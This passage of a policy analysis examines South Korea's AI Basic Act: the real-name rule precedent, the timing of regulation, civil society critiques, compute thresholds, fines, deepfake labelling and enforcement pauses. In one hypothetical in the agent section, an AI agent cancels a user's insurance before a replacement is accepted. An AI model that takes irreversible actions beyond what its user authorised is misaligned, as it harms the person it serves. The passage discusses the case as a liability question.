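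The link is weaker than it looks, though. The Korea Times reported in 2010 that websites had collected registration numbers before the government imposed any checks. Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* reports that most large sites already verified identity at sign-up, so existing members had to do nothing new when the rule began. The KCC also exempted personal homepages and social networks, which were Cyworld's main business. SK Communications would probably have held millions of registration numbers even without the rule. The rule made matters worse mainly by forcing the sites it covered to keep the data for as long as a post stayed online, possibly indefinitely.

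The government also had ample warning, almost three years before the big theft. In October 2008, the same month it announced the wider checks, the KCC told about 1,176 websites to offer a way to join without the registration number, because so much personal data had already leaked (Korea Information Society, *Korean Websites to Stop Using Citizen's National Identification Numbers*, 2008). Officials could see the danger from leaks at home and didn't need another country to make the mistake first.

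### Whether people behaved better

The real-name rule was supposed to reduce abuse and libel, but doubts arose within weeks of its start. When the Taliban kidnapped 23 Koreans in Afghanistan in July 2007, users flooded the big portals with posts saying the hostages deserved it, even though the two largest, Naver and Daum, had begun checking identities on 1 July (Kim 2007, *Malicious Internet Warriors Dodge Real-Name System*).

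The KCC's own study found that malicious comments fell from 13.9 percent of all forum messages in 2007 to 13 percent in 2008, according to a Korea IT Times article quoted in Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012). The 2007 figure may include several months in which the rule already applied, so its full effect could have been a little larger.

Cho and Kim had better data. They measured the share of posts on two political forums that contained any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the rule began. On a forum where people used nicknames, the share fell from 5.16 to 3.71 percent. Around the same date in 2006, without any rule, it had risen from 5.95 to 6.68 percent. On a newspaper's forum, where users already posted under their real names, the share hardly changed. This fits the idea that people swear less when someone can trace them.

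The improvement may have come partly from a change in who was posting. Cho and Kim followed individual users and found that, among those who had sworn before the rule, light users swore less afterwards and heavy users swore more.

A later study found more abuse where the rule applied. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, analysed 13,219 comments on 26 news sites during the election campaign of April 2012, when the rule was on its way out and 21 of the sites no longer checked identities. Here is how the figures compare:

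| Source | What it measured | Before or without the rule | After or with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| KCC study | Malicious messages on forums, 2007 and 2008 | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| Cho and Kim, nickname forum | Posts with swear words, 60 days before and after | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Cho and Kim, real-name forum | Posts with swear words, 60 days before and after | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Cho and Kwon | Comments with swearing or name-calling, April 2012 | 11.5% | 18.1% |

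The last result doesn't show that identity checks make people ruder. People who wrote ten or more comments produced almost half of all comments on the sites that still checked identities, but only about a fifth on the others. Cho and Kwon adjusted for how much each person wrote and still found a gap in rudeness, but the sites chose whether to keep the checks and may have differed in other ways.

Libel cases are no clearer as a measure. Court figures in Kim's 2008 report show 350 suits over online posts in 2006, 403 in 2007 and 213 in the first half of 2008. The rise could mean that libel continued, or that victims could now find out whom to sue.

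Choi, Choi and Lee, in *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea*, judged the rule a partial success because the public continued to support it. But public support isn't evidence of less abuse, and the legal study *Identifying the Problem* (2009) found the rule relatively ineffective against libel. The rule seems to have reduced swearing on some forums for some months and done little about the more serious harm.

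### Why the court rejected the rule

On 23 August 2012 all eight judges of the Constitutional Court found the rule unconstitutional, as Lee (2012) reported in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*. They accepted that fighting abuse was a legitimate aim, but thought that checking everyone's identity in advance went further than necessary, discouraged lawful speech and put personal data at risk. The police could already trace many offenders through their internet addresses, websites could take harmful posts down, and victims could sue. The KCC's own research had not shown a significant fall in abusive posts.

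They also pointed out how easily people could avoid it. In April 2009 YouTube had refused to check identities and instead blocked uploads and comments for anyone whose country setting was South Korea. Users changed the setting and kept uploading and commenting. The regulator eventually exempted YouTube, while Korean websites continued to pay for the checks. The court concluded that people can easily avoid an internet rule that differs greatly from rules elsewhere.

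This part of the ruling helps Mok most. Google could do without Korean comments on YouTube more easily than South Korea could do without YouTube, which supports the point about middle powers. But the judges objected that South Korea was alone in having such a rule, and a country that goes first stays alone only if others don't follow. Hardly any did in this case, although Beijing introduced real-name registration for microblogs in 2012 and China soon extended it nationwide. Caragliano notes that Chinese supporters of real-name registration cited South Korea as a good example.

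Waiting for foreign results would have taught the Assembly little, because no other country was testing such a rule in 2007. But the Assembly could have studied the alternatives other countries used. The court said that the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan relied largely on voluntary moderation or dealt with illegal posts after they appeared.

South Korea's own National Human Rights Commission had also raised the main objection. In February 2004 it warned that a real-name policy presumed everyone who posted would spread lies or libel. In 2012 the court made almost the same criticism, that the rule treated all citizens as potential wrongdoers. A separate real-name requirement for news sites during election campaigns survived that ruling until the court struck it down in January 2021 (Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election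 Campaigns* (2021)). Lawmakers who kept that requirement after the 2012 ruling already had experience to learn from.

So the rule failed mostly because it was a poor one, and Korea being alone in having it made things worse. Its scope was part of the problem. Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System on Public Institution* that in 2022 the Constitutional Court voted five to four to uphold identity checks on message boards run by public institutions.

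The AI Basic Act is less likely to fail in the same way. Europe and California have similar laws, so a foreign company can't dismiss it as peculiar to Korea, and it doesn't make websites store millions of identity numbers. One of the court's technical criticisms still applies. The judges found estimates of daily users unreliable because it was unclear how to count repeat visits or people abroad. The AI Basic Act also uses daily users to decide which foreign companies need a representative, but it counts only users in South Korea, which removes part of the problem, and much less depends on the count.

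### The 2020 data laws

Mok's other precedent is a package of three laws on personal data, communications networks and credit information, which Koreans call the "Data 3 Law". According to Mok, the 2020 versions allowed courts to punish people responsible for a data breach with up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won. Mok thinks these penalties fell on the victims of sophisticated attacks and discouraged small companies from adopting digital technology. Mok says a 2023 revision largely replaced criminal liability with smaller administrative fines and corrective measures.

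Mok gives no figures for the effect on small companies, and it would be hard to separate from the effect of the pandemic, which pushed many of them online in the same years. A prison term for a manager whose company was hacked could well be a bad idea. It might, for example, make companies hide breaches instead of reporting them. But the penalty would have that fault no matter when a country adopted it.

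South Korea also wasn't first in this field, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation had applied since May 2018. Mok doesn't claim it was, and uses the example to show lawmakers going "too far and too fast". If the criticism is right, South Korea made this mistake when it had plenty of foreign experience to draw on. The example therefore supports a warning about careless lawmaking, but weakens the claim that going first causes the trouble.

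### When waiting pays

The precedents are weak, but the first step of Mok's argument could still be right. Suppose acting now brings protection worth b in the first year. The rule has probability p of proving wrong, which would cause a loss of L. A country that waits gives up b, but it sees from other countries whether the rule works and avoids the loss. A country should therefore act now if b is greater than p times L.

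If b is 4 and L is 10, a country should act when p is 0.3, because the expected loss of 3 is less than b. When p is 0.5, the expected loss is 5 and waiting is better. The two options are equal when p is 0.4. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured b, L or p for the AI Basic Act.

The result depends on the assumption that people get the protection in the first year even if the rule turns out to be a mistake. If a wrong rule protects nobody, the expected benefit at p = 0.3 falls to 2.8, and waiting is slightly better.

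The model also assumes that waiting always reveals the mistake. If waiting reveals it only half the time, the country still adopts the bad rule later in the other half of cases, so waiting saves only half of the expected loss. The table includes this case and two others that are relevant to the replies to Mok.

| Situation | p | Benefit of acting now | Expected loss that waiting avoids | Better choice |
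|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule is probably right | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | Act |
| Rule is as likely wrong as right | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | Wait |
| Same, but waiting reveals a mistake only half the time | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | Act |
| Same as the second case, but the wait lasts three years | 0.5 | 12 | 5 | Act |
| Same as the second case, but a later rule costs 2 more to impose | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | Act |

For the real-name rule, the chance of learning from abroad was close to zero. For the AI Basic Act, it depends mostly on Europe.

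Low fines and the grace period should keep L small in South Korea. But b was also small at the start, at least for high-impact AI, because the rules applied to almost nobody. Such rules are harmless for the same reason, but a country gains nothing by adopting them first.

### What South Korea could learn from Europe

Defenders of the Act can reply that Korean lawmakers had a finished text to study. The Assembly voted seven months after the EU had adopted its AI Act, which European institutions had debated for three years. The two laws share a basic design.

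A finished legal text helps lawmakers draft their own, but it can't show how companies and officials behave once the rules apply. Mok points out that most of Europe's rules had not taken effect when the Korean law did. If South Korea had waited until the summer of 2026, it would have learned that Europe was postponing its rules for most high-risk systems.

Some of the Act's known gaps, such as the doubt about a bank's in-house AI, exist because South Korea departed from the European model, which also places duties on organisations that use high-risk systems. South Korea could have avoided this doubt by following that model more closely, without waiting.

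Europe's and China's experiences are discouraging for countries that want to lead on AI regulation. Leicht's *A Moving Target* uses the EU AI Act as an example of why pursuing regulatory leadership is a "treacherous basis for technology regulation". China's early AI rules, including their terminology, became outdated when generative AI spread, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation*. In the model, p is high when the technology is changing quickly.

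Yet Leicht also objects to limiting a government's ability to act, because AI might require urgent action at any time. Chinese regulators had to write new rules for generative AI soon afterwards, but if they had waited for AI to settle down, they would still have no AI rules.

### Harm during the wait and the Collingridge dilemma

Mok considers the harm a bad rule can do but not the harm that occurs while a country has no rule. A better law in 2029 would not help someone whom a faulty hiring tool rejects in 2026. Waiting for European results would take about that long. The EU's rules for most high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027, so they will not have been in force for a full year until the end of 2028, nearly three years after the Korean law took effect.

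If each year of protection is worth 4, three years are worth 12. If L is 10, acting would be better than waiting even if the rule were certain to prove wrong, as long as the country corrected it after a year and still got the protection. The loss would be more than 10 if a bad rule stayed in place for all three years. If the rule protects hardly anyone, the country loses little by waiting a long time.

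Waiting can also make a rule harder to impose. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, and it became known as the Collingridge dilemma. As Chesterman (2023) explains it, a government could control a technology early on but doesn't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. Chesterman concludes that the question for new technologies is when to regulate, not whether to.

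If Korean employers reorganise their recruitment around AI rankings and dismiss the staff who used to read applications, a later law requiring careful human review would force them to hire and train such staff again. Employers would lobby against that law. In the table's last case, this additional cost of 2 makes acting the better choice.

Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it develops quickly, works in ways outsiders can't inspect and spreads across many sectors, where one failure can set off others. These features strengthen both the case for waiting, because fast development makes an early rule more likely to miss its target, and the case for acting early, because wide use makes a late rule more expensive.

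Rules can become entrenched too. The real-name checks gave credit bureaus a line of business, and the version for election campaigns lasted more than eight years after the court rejected the general rule. If lawmakers find it as hard to repeal a bad law as to restrain an established technology, acting early also has a lasting disadvantage.

The dilemma also applies differently to a country of South Korea's size. Early control helps most when a government can influence how developers design a technology, and most leading AI developers are American or Chinese. South Korea can do little to stop a frontier model from becoming established worldwide, but it has far more control over how Korean banks, employers and hospitals use AI. The case for an early law is therefore stronger for those uses than for the safety duties on the most powerful models.

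## Whether the law goes too far or not far enough

An early law on how Korean banks, employers and hospitals use AI is worth having only if it protects the people they use it on. Commentators have disagreed about the Act from the start. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that startups thought it went too far and civil society groups thought it did not go far enough. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026), in the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, found the same split in July.

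Startups and civil society groups mostly criticize different things about the law, so both can be right. Startups object to vague duties and paperwork, while civil society groups object that the duties protect the wrong people. Criticism from both sides therefore doesn't show that the law is about right.

### What civil society and the human rights commission want

On 23 January 2026, the day after the Act took effect, four Korean groups issued a joint statement whose title, in Park's translation, says the Act "turns a blind eye to citizens' safety and human rights". The groups were Minbyun (an association of human rights lawyers), the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. Campaigners had made similar statements in each of the three previous years. They want a law closer to Europe's, with bans on some uses of AI.

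The National Human Rights Commission, a state body that can recommend changes but not order them, largely agreed with the campaigners. In September 2025 it objected to postponing the Act's regulatory provisions. On 21 December, a month before the Cabinet enacted the final decree, it asked the ministry to strengthen the draft's protection of human dignity and other rights. It also warned that the decree's lack of clarity would probably create gaps and loopholes, according to the Stimson Center paper.

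Workplace surveillance is one such gap. In August 2025, the steelmaker Hyundai Steel caused controversy by using robotic patrol dogs at its Dangjin plant, which critics saw as a way to monitor workers. Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, reported that the robots would probably not count as high-impact AI, because the draft rules generally left out surveillance technology that does not directly endanger life or physical safety. The statute's item on biometric analysis does not cover them either, since it applies only to criminal investigations and arrests.

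안 reports that a bill by Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party would add AI that strongly influences job placement, task allocation or personnel management. The bill would cover software that assigns shifts based on the robots' recordings, but it might still not cover a robot that only films workers.

### No banned uses

Oh Byung-il, the director of the Digital Justice Network, told Lee that the EU bans AI with high human rights risks while the Korean Act bans nothing. Oh's examples were facial recognition in public spaces, systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Oh is right about the difference, though the European bans have exceptions, especially for the police.

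A ban takes a product off the market, which the Act's other duties cannot do. A company that must manage a product's risks may keep selling it once it has the required plans and records.

Suppose a company sells schools a camera system that it says can detect boredom from pupils' faces. The EU prohibits this. In South Korea the system would be high-impact only if it counted as assessing pupils, and even then the company could sell it. If it did not count, the company would not have to tell the school that the product used AI, because that duty applies only to high-impact and generative AI. The company's only duty under the Act would be to check whether the system was high-impact.

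When a country regulates early, its lawmakers have to define a banned practice precisely before they have seen many examples of it, and a badly worded ban can stop useful products. For instance, a system that detects a driver's drowsiness from the face resembles one that detects a pupil's boredom. But a ban limited to schools and workplaces would avoid much of that problem, and South Korea could have copied the wording from a European text that was already final.

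### Users, patients and the exception for human decisions

Lee notes that a hospital that buys software to help diagnose cancer does not have to tell the patient anything under the Act, because the ministry counts hospitals as users.

The ministry's guidelines soften this a little by recommending that companies also consider people who are directly affected by a system but are not its users. Park points out that the statute gives no basis for this, so a company could probably ignore it. Under the guidelines, companies should also try to compensate users after an incident, which in the hospital's case means compensating the hospital. Patients could benefit from the impact assessment, but a company that skips it faces neither an order nor a fine.

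The guidelines also limit high-impact AI largely to systems that act without human involvement. In hiring, the category covers fully automated decisions, and in health care it covers services in which doctors cannot actively intervene. It is somewhat wider for loans, where it includes some reviews that AI significantly affects.

There is a reasonable argument for treating these cases differently. A doctor who reads the scan can notice that the software has missed a tumour, and the patient can hold the doctor responsible. But this works only if the doctor has the time and confidence to disagree with the software. The hospital could ensure that, but the Act doesn't require it to because the hospital is a user. The developer can avoid the stricter duties because a doctor decides, so the Act doesn't require anyone to make sure that the doctor's check is more than a formality.

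The same problem can arise in public welfare. A Korean report published by APC (2025), an international network of digital rights groups, describes concerns about AI systems for detecting welfare fraud. The statute's list includes decisions about eligibility for public services, but the guidelines cover them only in certain fully automated forms. If the system flags a recipient and an official decides whether to stop the payments, it could fall outside the category. A recipient who is wrongly flagged may still have to answer an investigation.

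Korean data protection law fills only part of this gap. It gives people the right to an explanation of automated decisions and, in some cases, the right to refuse them, but these rights also apply only when no human makes the decision.

The enforcement decree also exempts digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the duties for high-impact AI if their operators comply with the laws for their own industries. This prevents companies from doing the same work twice. But fully self-driving vehicles, the only systems that officials thought met the high-impact test in January, could therefore be exempt from some of the duties.

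### A design that burdens startups and leaves people out

Some of the complaints from both sides stem from how South Korea divides duties among companies. Park gives the example of a developer that makes a hiring tool, a startup that resells it, a company that uses it and a person who applies for a job there. The EU AI Act places fairly few duties on the startup. The Korean guidelines treat the hiring company as a user without duties, so the startup has to take on several that would make more sense for the hiring company.

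If the tool is high-impact, the startup is supposed to monitor it in use, collect feedback and arrange human supervision. It should also try to assess the effect on people's basic rights before it knows who will use the tool or how, which Park calls an imaginary assessment. The law goes too far for the startup but not far enough for the applicant, since the company that makes the decision has no obligations to the applicant.

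The guidelines cause a similar difficulty for developers who publish a model for anyone to download. Under the guidelines, developers should give information and training to the companies that build services on their models, but these developers may not know who those companies are.

Moving some duties to the hiring company would help both the startup and the applicant. But it would also create new work for employers, hospitals and banks across the economy. The ministry left these organizations out because it worried about that burden.

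### What the computing threshold counts

The dispute over the most powerful models is partly about the threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications.

The threshold counts the total number of operations used to train a system, as Digital Today correctly reports. Some accounts, including the Stimson Center paper and Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, describe it as operations per second, an easy mistake because the abbreviation "FLOPs" can mean either.

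A single modern AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second, so a speed of 10^26 operations per second would take about a hundred billion chips. No developer has anything close to that many, so the rule would never apply if the threshold were a speed. A total of 10^26 operations is within reach, because a data centre that sustained 10^19 operations per second would get there in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

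Outsiders can estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

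For a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens, this formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, slightly above the Korean threshold. The same model trained on half as many tokens would need 6 × 10^25 operations and fall below the threshold. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. If the first model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total would be 1.2 × 10^25.

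That last model would still exceed 10^25, the threshold above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Min cites the tenfold difference as evidence that the Korean government wanted very few models to qualify.

A model over the threshold can still be exempt if it doesn't meet the decree's other two conditions, state-of-the-art technology and a risk of broad and serious effects. The research group Epoch AI, which Park cites, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 3.8 × 10^26. If those estimates are right, both models were well over the threshold, so officials must have relied on the other two conditions when they said in January 2026 that no model qualified.

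Those conditions contain no numbers. "State of the art" also changes quickly, and models that led the field in 2025 no longer did by December 2026. Their successors probably exceed the threshold too, but developers rarely publish the figures needed to check. As far as is publicly known, the ministry had not named any qualifying model by then. The vague conditions spare some companies. They also make the law harder to predict, because a developer can calculate its own compute but can only guess how the ministry will judge the other conditions.

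Park wants the ministry to reconsider the threshold for another reason. It counts only the computing used to train a model, but a model can also become more capable by doing more computing when it answers. If one company used a model for instant replies and another used the same model to work on a problem for hours, the threshold would treat both uses alike, even if it were lowered to 10^25.

According to 안, Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party introduced a bill in August 2026 that would let the state designate models that threaten national security or public safety. Developers would know from such a list whether the rules cover them, but officials would have wide discretion unless the law set out the criteria.

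### Small fines and large ones

Critics usually compare South Korea's maximum fine of 30 million won with the EU's maximum of 35 million euros (about $41 million), which is roughly 2,000 times as much. Choi notes that the EU limit is even higher for larger companies, at 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

The comparison is slightly unfair because the EU reserves its largest fines for banned practices, and South Korea's law doesn't ban any. For a missing label, the closer equivalent is the EU's limit of 15 million euros or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. The 30 million won in the table is about 17,000 euros.

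| Worldwide annual turnover | South Korea's largest fine | EU limit for a missing label | EU limit for a banned practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million euros (small startup) | 17,000 euros | 30,000 euros | 70,000 euros |
| 1 billion euros | 17,000 euros | 30 million euros | 70 million euros |
| 100 billion euros | 17,000 euros | 3 billion euros | 7 billion euros |

For a missing label, the small startup could be fined up to 1.7 percent of its turnover in Korea, which could hurt. That is more than half the European maximum for the same startup. The Korean fine would be negligible for the largest company. A flat limit is therefore hardest on the companies that complain most about the Act and has little effect on those that civil society groups worry about most.

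The ministry can also order a company to suspend an activity, but the fine for ignoring the order has the same limit. A company that earned more than the maximum fine from the activity in a day could profit by ignoring the order and paying, unless it feared for its reputation or expected further orders.

The Stimson Center paper recommends higher fines and a phased timetable for enforcing the duties, instead of a longer grace period. Linking the fine to turnover would address both camps' concerns better than raising the flat limit, because a startup's maximum fine could stay the same or fall.

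### What the Act would do about Grok

In January 2026, people could use Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to turn ordinary photos into sexually explicit ones. The Stimson Center paper uses this case to show how little the Act does for victims.

A company that offered such a service would comply with the Act's rules on notice and labels even if a labelled image showed a real woman without her consent. Other people might learn from the label that the picture was fake, but the label would not undo the humiliation or stop the next user from making another picture.

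The duties for high-impact AI do not cover image tools. The safety duties for high-performance AI come closer to covering them, because they address risks to basic rights. But officials did not think Grok 4 met all the conditions for those duties, and Grok's image function may rely on a different model.

Other Korean laws do more. A 2024 law made it a crime to view sexually explicit deepfakes. The Stimson Center paper puts the maximum penalty for making one with intent to distribute it at five years in prison and a fine of about 50 million won, but lawmakers raised the prison term to seven years in 2024. Data protection law may also apply, because a photo of a recognisable person is personal data. Min considers that law, which has a strong enforcement agency, the only Korean one with real power over AI companies.

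| Who | AI Basic Act | Other Korean law |
|---|---|---|
| Company that offers the image tool | Must give notice and label realistic images | Data protection law may limit its use of the photo |
| Person who makes the image | No duties | Can go to prison |
| Person who views it | No duties | Commits a crime |
| Platform where it circulates | No clear duty to keep the label | Rules on harmful or false content may apply |
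| Person in the photo | No right to compensation | Can report the crime or sue |

Election deepfakes follow the same pattern. During the 2025 presidential campaign, AI-generated photos showed candidate Lee Jae-myung bowing to a statue of Mao Zedong. The Act would treat such a picture as realistic output that needs a label. The election law bans election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, whoever makes them.

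Defenders of the Act can fairly say that it was never the only protection and that a prison sentence deters people better than a labelling rule. But criminal law mostly applies after someone has made a sexual image of a person without their consent, and the police have to find each offender separately. A rule for AI companies could stop thousands of images at once. The EU's amended AI Act bans AI systems for making such images from 2 December 2026. South Korea could add a similar ban without affecting the startups that worry about having to label cartoons.

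### Labels that people can remove

The government had presented labels as an answer to deepfakes from early on. In August 2024, Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark* reported that the ministry would add a watermark requirement to the Act as a countermeasure.

Park notes that people can remove a visible mark by cropping the picture or cutting the clip. A ZDNet Korea headline in October 2026 summed up the complaint that a watermark is useless once someone erases it. Users who do this don't violate the Act, so the rule works best on people who don't intend to deceive anyone.

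Park Ji-yeon, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, said at a seminar on 16 November that part of the problem is that the law does not clearly require social networks and streaming services to keep the labels on material they distribute. She wants a separate law for this instead of an amendment to the Act, according to 홍 (2026), in *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백*.

A duty for platforms would help with some ways of removing labels but not others. It could stop a platform from stripping out the hidden data when it compresses an uploaded video. If an invisible mark survived cropping, the platform could also detect it and restore the visible label. That would require platforms and AI developers to agree on common technical standards. A platform cannot restore a label if the mark is gone or the AI tool never added one.

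Keeping a label on every copy is sometimes impractical. A game can mix AI-made backgrounds and characters with ordinary artwork in real time, and players constantly take screenshots. Jung Ho-seon, a lawyer at Yoon & Yang, considers it nearly impossible to watermark all of this perfectly. He recommends a general notice on the loading screen or in the terms of service (문, 2026, *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?*). Few people would mind this for a fantasy game, but screenshots would then circulate with no sign that AI had made part of them.

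Jung Jooyeon of Startup Alliance warned in a personal paper, *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가* (2026), that labelling could become a formality that adds to companies' work and does little to prevent harm. Labels could also make unlabelled fakes more convincing, because if most honest companies label their output, viewers may assume that anything without a label is real.

Lawmakers disagree about whether to tighten or loosen the law. In May 2026, some proposed a stricter watermark mandate (Jung, 2026, *Korean bill seeks strict watermark mandate on AI-generated content*). The bill that would exempt simple editing followed two months later. A law could do both, with stronger rules for realistic fakes and fewer for colour correction.

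### When an AI agent causes the damage

The Act contains even less about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as purchases and bookings for their users. Suppose someone asks an agent to find cheaper car insurance. The agent cancels the old policy before the new insurer has accepted the application, and the user has an accident the next day. The fault could lie with the model, the company that built the agent, the insurer's website or the user's instructions.

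Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the November seminar that an agent can take many steps in a short time, which makes it hard to find the one that went wrong. A model may also work properly when the developer supplies it and become faulty after an update. According to 김, Jeong thinks the Act does not adequately cover how developers and operators should share responsibility or how victims can get compensation. The list of articles published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) has no heading on either subject.

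Victims can still sue under the ordinary law of damages, but they would usually need evidence from inside a system they cannot inspect. Jeong therefore wants companies to keep records that let others reconstruct an accident. But an agent that reads a user's email also records information about the people who wrote it. 홍 reports Park Ji-yeon's view that the user's consent is not always enough to justify keeping such records and that the law should provide a basis for doing so.

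Human approval is another partial remedy. It comes too late if the agent asks only after cancelling the policy, and it saves the user little work if the agent asks before every click. Jeong suggests deciding in advance which actions need approval. In the insurance example, the agent could compare prices freely but would have to ask before cancelling anything.

For now, companies deal with the gap through their terms of service and approval screens just before payment. This gives users some protection, but companies write the terms themselves and can use them to pass losses on to the customer. A bill by Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party would require companies to set limits on an agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. The ministry prefers to start with safety guidelines because it thinks the debate is not yet mature enough for a law.

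The omission is only weak evidence against acting early, because the EU AI Act has no rules on compensation either, so South Korea could not have copied any from it. Jeong also warns against adding rules just because people expect problems, and wants the government to estimate the social and economic effects first. Guidelines are a sensible start for permissions and records, but they cannot give an injured person a right to compensation.

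### Where the two camps agree

Both camps want clearer definitions. At a parliamentary hearing in February 2025, Park Seong-ho, chair of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, asked the government to define the targets of regulation clearly in the decree, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. Ten months later, the human rights commission criticised the draft decree as unclear.

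The agreement is limited, though. A decree stating that hiring software is high-impact only when no human reviews the result would be clear. Many startups would welcome it, but civil society groups would see it as confirming the loophole. If an equally clear decree covered all software that ranks applicants, civil society groups would welcome it and many startups would object.

The two sides also disagree about timing. At the same hearing, industry asked for a grace period of two or three years. In April 2025 the lawmaker Hwang Jeong-a introduced a bill to postpone the regulatory provisions for three years, but the bill did not win enough support in committee. The human rights commission opposed postponement, and civil society groups criticised the later decision to suspend fines.

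| Issue | Startups and industry groups | Civil society groups and the human rights commission | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of high-impact AI | Clear and narrow | Clear and broad | On clarity only |
| Who carries the duties | Less work for companies that build on or resell others' AI | Duties for hospitals, employers and banks too | Partly, since some duties could move to those organisations |
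| Labels | Exemptions for minor edits, and more responsibility for model developers | Protection from deepfakes that goes beyond labels | Partly, since lighter rules for harmless content need not weaken those for deepfakes |
| Banned uses | Not a common demand | Bans like those in the EU | No |
| Fines | A long grace period | Penalties without a long delay | No |
| Start of the duties | Later | On schedule | No |

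## Whether the law can be corrected while it is in force

The government settled the dispute over timing with a compromise. It kept the starting date of 22 January 2026, but promised not to fine companies for at least a year and began revising the rules before they applied. This weakens the case for waiting, because an early mistake does little damage if the state holds back penalties and corrects the rule quickly.

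### How the pause on fines grew

Hwang Jeong-a's bill of April 2025 would have postponed the Act's regulatory provisions for three years, to January 2029. The ministry decided against this when it released the draft decree in September. *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the duties would begin on schedule and only the fines would be delayed.

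The pause widened over the following months. On 17 September officials set its length at a minimum of one year and offered companies consulting and financial support, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. On 29 October the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told a parliamentary audit that the ministry was considering a pause on investigations too, because startups felt under pressure. Asia Business Daily reported that Hwang asked for three years without investigations or fines for startups and venture companies. The Ministry of Science and ICT's November announcement, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the promise of at least a year without fines. By the time the law took effect, the pause also covered investigations, as Shin & Kim noted. Startups did not get the three years Hwang had requested.

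A longer pause for small companies makes some sense, since compliance costs them more per employee. But a small company's hiring tool can reject as many applicants as a large company's, and large employers could buy these tools from small suppliers.

Pausing investigations matters more than pausing fines, because an investigation normally comes before any corrective order. Under the September plans, the ministry may skip the investigation if it already has enough evidence or considers a complaint unjustified. Without investigations, most cases never start, including those that would have ended in a correction without a fine.

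The ministry can still act in exceptional cases. Chambers gives fatal accidents and human rights violations as examples. Suppose a company sells a hiring tool that rejects applicants without human review, and the company has no plan for managing the tool's risks. In 2026 the ministry would normally offer the company advice. But if the tool were found to reject every applicant with a disability, the ministry could treat this as a human rights violation and investigate at once. The exception helps only after someone has noticed the harm that the risk plan is supposed to prevent.

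Min quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". That fairly describes the penalties, but a delay until 2029 would also have removed the duties. Companies would then have had much less reason to send questions to the support desk, as would Anthropic to appoint a representative, and banks and hospitals to ask their suppliers to promise compliance.

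### When fines could begin

The grace period could end on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. The ministry has said it may extend the period, but as of early December 2026 no extension or end date was publicly known.

In September the Seoul Shinmun, a daily newspaper, reported that the ministry had begun to revise its guidelines on which AI is high-impact and what its operators must do. Officials aimed to publish the new version in January 2027 and promised it by the middle of that year at the latest. If fines began in January and the new guidelines came out in June, companies could be fined for five months under criteria that the ministry was already replacing. This is a reason to extend at least part of the grace period on fines.

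The ministry has missed such a target before. It planned to release the draft decree by the end of June 2025 but published it on 8 September, according to the Stimson Center paper. The paper proposes phased enforcement with higher fines instead of a longer grace period, but does not specify which duties should come first. Enforcement could sensibly begin with the duty to tell users about AI, which is cheap to meet and fairly clear, and leave high-impact AI until the new guidelines are out. Starting with the domestic representative would be simpler, but it would expose only foreign companies to fines, which would invite a complaint from Washington.

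The ministry can set the phases itself because the pause is its own policy, but only the Assembly can raise the maximum fine. A timetable can also slip. The paper recommends the EU's phased approach as a model, but less than three weeks after the paper appeared, an EU amendment took effect that postponed the EU's rules for high-risk systems.

Starting enforcement also requires staff. The National Information Society Agency has eight employees for high-impact AI, all of whom have other duties. If they had no time to prepare inspections, fines announced for January would have little effect.

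### The revisions so far

The government made its most useful revision before the law took effect. The ministry published the first guidelines in September 2025 and collected comments for about four months. Chambers found that the transparency guidelines changed the most, with simpler labelling allowed for output that stays inside a service. This saved chatbot and game companies some work with little harm to the public.

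The Assembly also passed an amendment to the Act itself on 30 December 2025, 23 days before the law took effect, according to Shin & Kim. The parts on reorganising the presidential AI council and supporting specialist staff applied from the law's first day, 22 January. The council's name changed from "National AI Committee" to "National AI Strategy Committee", which Min sees as a move from oversight towards economic growth.

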